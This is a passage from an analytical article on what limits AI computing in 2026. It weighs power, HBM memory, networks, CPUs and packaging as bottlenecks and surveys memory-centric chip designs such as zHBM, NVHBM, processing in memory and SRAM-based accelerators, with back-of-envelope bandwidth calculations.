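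Outside observers disagree about how much power limits AI computing. *AI has a physics problem*, by the venture capital firm Mayfield, calls power and cooling "the gate everything else passes through". According to Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026), the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis does not think power is the ultimate limit, because there are ways around it. He compared the search for the bottleneck to whack-a-mole, and in March he thought the bottleneck might be moving back to chip manufacturing. Ways around a power shortage still take time and money, so power could still be the first constraint at a particular site.

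Qualcomm's favourite measure, tokens per watt, describes how well a system uses power. For a site with a fixed supply,

$$\text{tokens per second} = \text{power in watts} \times \text{tokens per joule}$$

A joule is one watt for one second, so "tokens per watt" is shorthand for the last term. The operator can raise output by finding more power or by getting more tokens from each joule. Better memory helps with the second, so an operator short of power also has a reason to want it. According to slides by Ralph Wittig of AMD, published by Stanford (2026), up to 90% of HBM's power goes into moving data, mostly sideways. If the share were 90%, a new design that halved that movement would cut the memory's power use by 45% at the same speed.

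### Networks

At the summit, Broadcom argued for Ethernet, the standard kind of data network. 李 reports that Hasan Siraj, who manages products at Broadcom, promised a five-year total cost more than 30% below that of the alternatives. This claim compares Ethernet with other networks, so it is no evidence that networks limit output more than memory does.

Broadcom's newest switch chip, Tomahawk 6, can carry 102.4 terabits (12.8 terabytes) a second. A single Rubin GPU reads its HBM at 19.2 terabytes a second, 1.5 times the bandwidth of the whole switch. Designers therefore try to keep weights and caches next to the processor and send only small results over the network. Each generation of the switch doubles its bandwidth, but that does little when messages are small and delay matters most.

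The case for the network as the main bottleneck is strongest in large services that run mixture-of-experts models. Mayfield's account also cites Google's Amin Vahdat as saying that moving data costs more than computing, and that every level of memory and the networks between them are becoming constraints at once. Some remedies ease more than one of these constraints. In an interview about Marvell's shared memory pools, Anthony reports that optical links can move data with a quarter of the energy copper needs.

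### Processors and packaging

In the third quarter of 2026, Intel could not make enough server CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run a server's other software. AI agents need more CPUs because they run programs and searches between calls to the model. Martin mentions data centres with as many CPUs as GPUs, whereas one CPU has usually served several GPUs.

Tan gave three causes in October. Intel 3, one of Intel's manufacturing processes for server processors, was producing too few good chips and taking too long. The industry was short of the advanced organic substrates Intel uses for packaging. An explosion that killed two workers had also closed a factory in Israel. Two of these problems are specific to Intel, and buyers can also get CPUs from AMD or use designs based on Arm. An executive at a company that builds systems from Intel's chips told Martin he had not seen such shortages. He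 attributed this to the large server makers having secured enough supply for his kind of customer.

Expensive memory has made the CPU shortage a little easier to fix. Intel expected its PC sales to fall by 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, mainly because of memory prices and availability. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* reports that the company is now using some of its PC chip capacity to make server CPUs. CPUs therefore seem to be a smaller bottleneck than memory, at least for the industry as a whole.

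Packaging is a stronger candidate for the main bottleneck. Most large accelerators rely on CoWoS, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's process for joining processors and HBM on an interposer. James (2026) reports in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* that, as of June, TSMC had sold all of its CoWoS capacity through 2027. James calls Intel's process, EMIB, the only credible alternative and reports that Google has booked it for more than three million TPUs in 2028. But EMIB needs the same substrates that are already limiting Intel's CPU supply.

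An accelerator needs both HBM and advanced packaging, and makers have sold most of both in advance, so more HBM alone might add few accelerators in 2027. It is hard to say which limits accelerator production more, because neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish how many accelerators their capacity would allow. The memory shortage has the wider effect because it also limits ordinary servers, phones and PCs, which don't need TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

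Finished racks can also be late or unreliable. *内存瓶颈难破？*, 赵's summary of Bank of America's notes on the summit's second day, reports that AI labs and data-centre operators rate the speed of rack production and the reliability of the system as highly as chip design. AWS said it had greatly shortened the testing of new chips, which used to take six to nine months. Memory contributes to the reliability problem too. According to 황, Micron cited Meta's finding that HBM faults caused 17% of the unplanned interruptions during Llama 3's training, while the other 83% had other causes.

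The evidence supports memory as the first bottleneck for the industry's total output through 2027, with packaging close behind for accelerators. Some large buyers see it the same way. Slides from IDC (2026) quote Elon Musk, whose companies buy AI chips in large numbers, as saying that "maybe memory is an even bigger limiter than AI logic". But at a site already using all its available power, electricity is the first bottleneck, and within a single system, the first bottleneck depends on the model, the number of users and the network.

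### Designing from the memory outwards

Samsung gives the clearest definition of memory-centric design. Cho Sang-yeon, who runs its chip business in the Americas, explained it at an online conference in August, as reported by 권 (2026) in *조상연 삼성전자 美 총괄 "메모리 중심 컴퓨팅이 해법"…zHBM 2029년 뜬다*. Engineers usually choose a CPU or GPU and then find memory to go with it. Cho wants them to decide first how much bandwidth they need and then design the processor and packaging around that.

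Suppose a service runs the 70-billion-weight model for 100 people at once, generating 200 tokens a second for each, with 10,000 tokens of earlier text per conversation. Every 5 milliseconds, the system must read 70 gigabytes of weights and 328 gigabytes of caches, or about 80 terabytes a second. The calculations take only about 3,300 trillion operations a second. A memory-centric designer would start with that bandwidth and 400 gigabytes of capacity, then add just enough computing power to keep up. An operator using Rubins would need five to get the bandwidth, but would use less than 4% of their combined 8-bit computing speed.

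The same chip would be slow at prefill. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 1,500 trillion operations, which would take the memory-centric chip nearly half a second and a Rubin less than a tenth of a second. Memory-centric design therefore suits decode, but an operator would still want chips with high arithmetic throughput for reading prompts.

Cho also said that memory bandwidth determines how many tokens a second an inference service can produce, and that the industry does not yet properly understand this. The bandwidth claim is too strong for services with large batches and newer kinds of attention, which can run short of compute instead. Samsung has a commercial interest in the claim, since Cho describes its product as bandwidth rather than bits. Joungho Kim, a KAIST professor who helped develop HBM, is a supporter with less at stake. He predicts that today's GPU-centred systems will eventually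 give way to memory-centric ones, according to TrendForce's *“Father of HBM” Predicts Memory-Centric AI Shift as HBF Emerges* (2026).

Few of the designs that fit this description are on sale.

| Design | What changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung zHBM | HBM sits on top of the accelerator | specification in progress, products in 2029 or later |
| SK hynix processing in memory | memory chips do some of the arithmetic | presented at the summit, no shipping date |
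| Nvidia NVHBM | the memory controller moves into the HBM stack | announced, no shipping date |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | SRAM replaces HBM | part of the Vera Rubin platform |
| Google Frozen V2 | SRAM replaces HBM | analysts expect early production in 2027 |
| AWS Trainium | AWS judges the chip by bandwidth per unit of cost | in use |

### Moving memory closer to the processor

In zHBM, data travels vertically between the memory and the accelerator, so it avoids much of the sideways movement shown in Wittig's slides. The connections can also cover the whole face of the chip, while today's HBM has to connect along its edges. 李 reports that Samsung expects HBM5 to double the performance of HBM4E, and zHBM to reach four to eight times the performance of HBM5 with three times the performance per watt. By these figures, zHBM would use 1.3 to 2.7 times as much power as HBM5.

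That heat has to escape through a stack of memory. The temperature rise across a material is

$$\Delta T = P \times R$$

where P is the power passing through it as heat and R its thermal resistance. Samsung expects a thermal resistance 75% to 90% lower than with HBM5, partly because it would bond the layers directly with copper. Even with 2.7 times the power and only a 75% reduction, the temperature rise would be about a third smaller than with HBM5. This assumes that the power and resistance figures refer to the same parts of the package, which may not be so. At a panel held by Applied Materials, an Intel engineer described heat as a defining constraint on stacked chips, so it would be unwise to rely on Samsung's estimate before there is a working chip.

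Qualcomm's HBC puts the processor at the bottom of the stack. In November, d-Matrix, a young inference-chip company, presented a second-generation chip called Raptor that instead puts the DRAM underneath the processor, according to Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*. This places the processor, the hottest part, closest to the cooler, which usually sits on top.

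SK hynix's processing in memory goes further by putting arithmetic units on the DRAM chip itself, next to the cells. As with HBC, the KV cache can then stay in memory during attention, and only queries and results have to move.

Ma and Patterson object that the pieces of a model could be no larger than 32 to 64 megabytes. This limit matters less for KV caches than for weights, which makes attention the more promising use. In the Llama example, one layer's cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes 41 megabytes, and the attention heads work independently until the end of the step. One layer's weights take about 875 megabytes, so programmers would have to split them into at least 14 pieces and combine the results.

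SK hynix said that processing in memory would give a rack 288 times the capacity of one that relies on SRAM, according to 赵. The comparison leaves out speed, which is the main reason to buy SRAM systems.

### Nvidia's custom HBM

NVHBM is a smaller change. An accelerator's memory controller, the circuit that decides when to read, write and refresh the DRAM, normally takes up space on the processor. NVIDIA plans to put it in the base die of each HBM stack instead. The company promises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, 15% less memory power and up to 25% more free area on the processor. If a product achieved both the full bandwidth gain and the power saving, memory bandwidth per watt would rise by about half.

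How memory-centric the chip is will depend on how customers use the free area. If they fill it with arithmetic units, computing speed could rise by up to about 25%, almost as much as the bandwidth, which would leave the chip nearly as short of bandwidth relative to its computing speed as before. Using the area for SRAM or more memory connections would be closer to Cho's idea.

The ideas behind NVHBM were already public in August 2025, when *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) discussed custom HBM base dies from OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD, and the idea of moving the controller off the processor. Nvidia adds a standard version that several memory makers would produce, so that customers don't have to adapt their chips to each supplier. It offers this version to companies that design their own accelerators and connect them with Nvidia's links, and says it will use the same technology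 in its own future GPUs.

Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, will be the first outside company to work on NVHBM. That fits the measure its parent company promotes. While a system is memory-bound, the number of tokens it produces per dollar is

$$\frac{B}{C} \times \frac{N}{D}$$

where B is the bandwidth, C the cost of running the system per second, N the number of users and D the amount of data it reads for one step. For a given model and batch, the operator can improve only B/C, the bandwidth per unit of cost. The measure is less useful when the KV caches do not fit in memory, or when batches are so large that compute sets the limit. It also commits AWS to no particular technology. Amazon is working with Nvidia on NVHBM and, according to NAND Research, with Qualcomm on a custom chip built around HBC.

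### Chips that rely on SRAM

The fastest way to supply a processor with data is to keep everything in SRAM on the same chip, but that SRAM has little capacity. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so storing 70 gigabytes of weights would take 305 chips. Each chip could read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, but 160 exchanges between chips, at one microsecond each, would take 160 microseconds. Memory would account for only about 2% of the delay, so almost all further speedup would have to come from the network.

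SRAM chips could ease the shortages of both DRAM and packaging. The headline of *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026) describes a TPU for Google's Gemini models that would not need CoWoS packaging. Morgan Stanley expects early production in 2027 and full production by 2028. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, and it would come from the factories that make processors. If the founder of SemiAnalysis is right that chip manufacturing is becoming the bottleneck again, a large move to SRAM would make that bottleneck worse.

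### IRAM, Patterson's earlier attempt

In 1997, long before today's language models, Patterson and his colleagues at Berkeley published their case for IRAM, or intelligent RAM, which put a processor and its main memory on one DRAM chip. They expected 50 to 100 times the usual memory bandwidth and memory delays 5 to 10 times shorter. The project later produced VIRAM-1, a chip with 13 megabytes of DRAM and a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once.

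IRAM worked, but the idea did not spread to ordinary computers, partly because of manufacturing. DRAM makers design their transistors to leak as little charge as possible, while processor makers want transistors that switch quickly. A single chip had to use one process for both, so either the processor was slow or the memory took up too much room. The chip also had a fixed amount of memory, so a customer who needed more could not plug in another module.

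Ordinary computers were also improving quickly. Most programs reuse a small set of data, so an SRAM cache could hide much of DRAM's delay. Processors also got faster every year without requiring changes to software. The memory business was another obstacle, because DRAM was a commodity that buyers could get from several makers, while an IRAM chip would have tied them to one supplier.

Caches have lost their advantage with language models, because the accelerator rereads gigabytes of weights at every decode step and a small cache has little to reuse. Models have also outgrown what one chip can hold. Storing the 70-billion-weight model would take more than 5,000 VIRAM-1 chips, which is why today's designs stack many layers of memory.

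Manufacturers can now make the processor and the DRAM on separate wafers and bond them together, so each can use the process that suits it. Chen (2026) writes in *Breaking AI's memory wall* that shorter distances and denser connections between chips are driving new kinds of packaging. Processing near memory, which Ma and Patterson prefer to processing in memory, also allows separate manufacturing processes because it keeps the processor off the DRAM chip.

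Tan told an audience in August that he used to advise against investing in memory because it was a commodity, but that "now it has become different", according to Tom's Hardware. He called new memory architectures one of his pet projects and suggested stacking memory with CPUs. He has also hired Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of SK hynix, but has not announced a product.

Some old obstacles remain. Heat makes DRAM lose its charge faster, and buyers want more than one supplier, which is presumably why Nvidia stresses that several companies will make NVHBM. Rißka, in *HBM der Zukunft*, cautions that the best design on paper also has to work in mass production and for years of daily use. Wittig's slides still describe HBM beside the processor as the norm in data centres. It is therefore too early to speak of a memory-centric era, although some companies already design or choose chips with memory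 as the priority, such as Trainium and the Groq 3 LPU.
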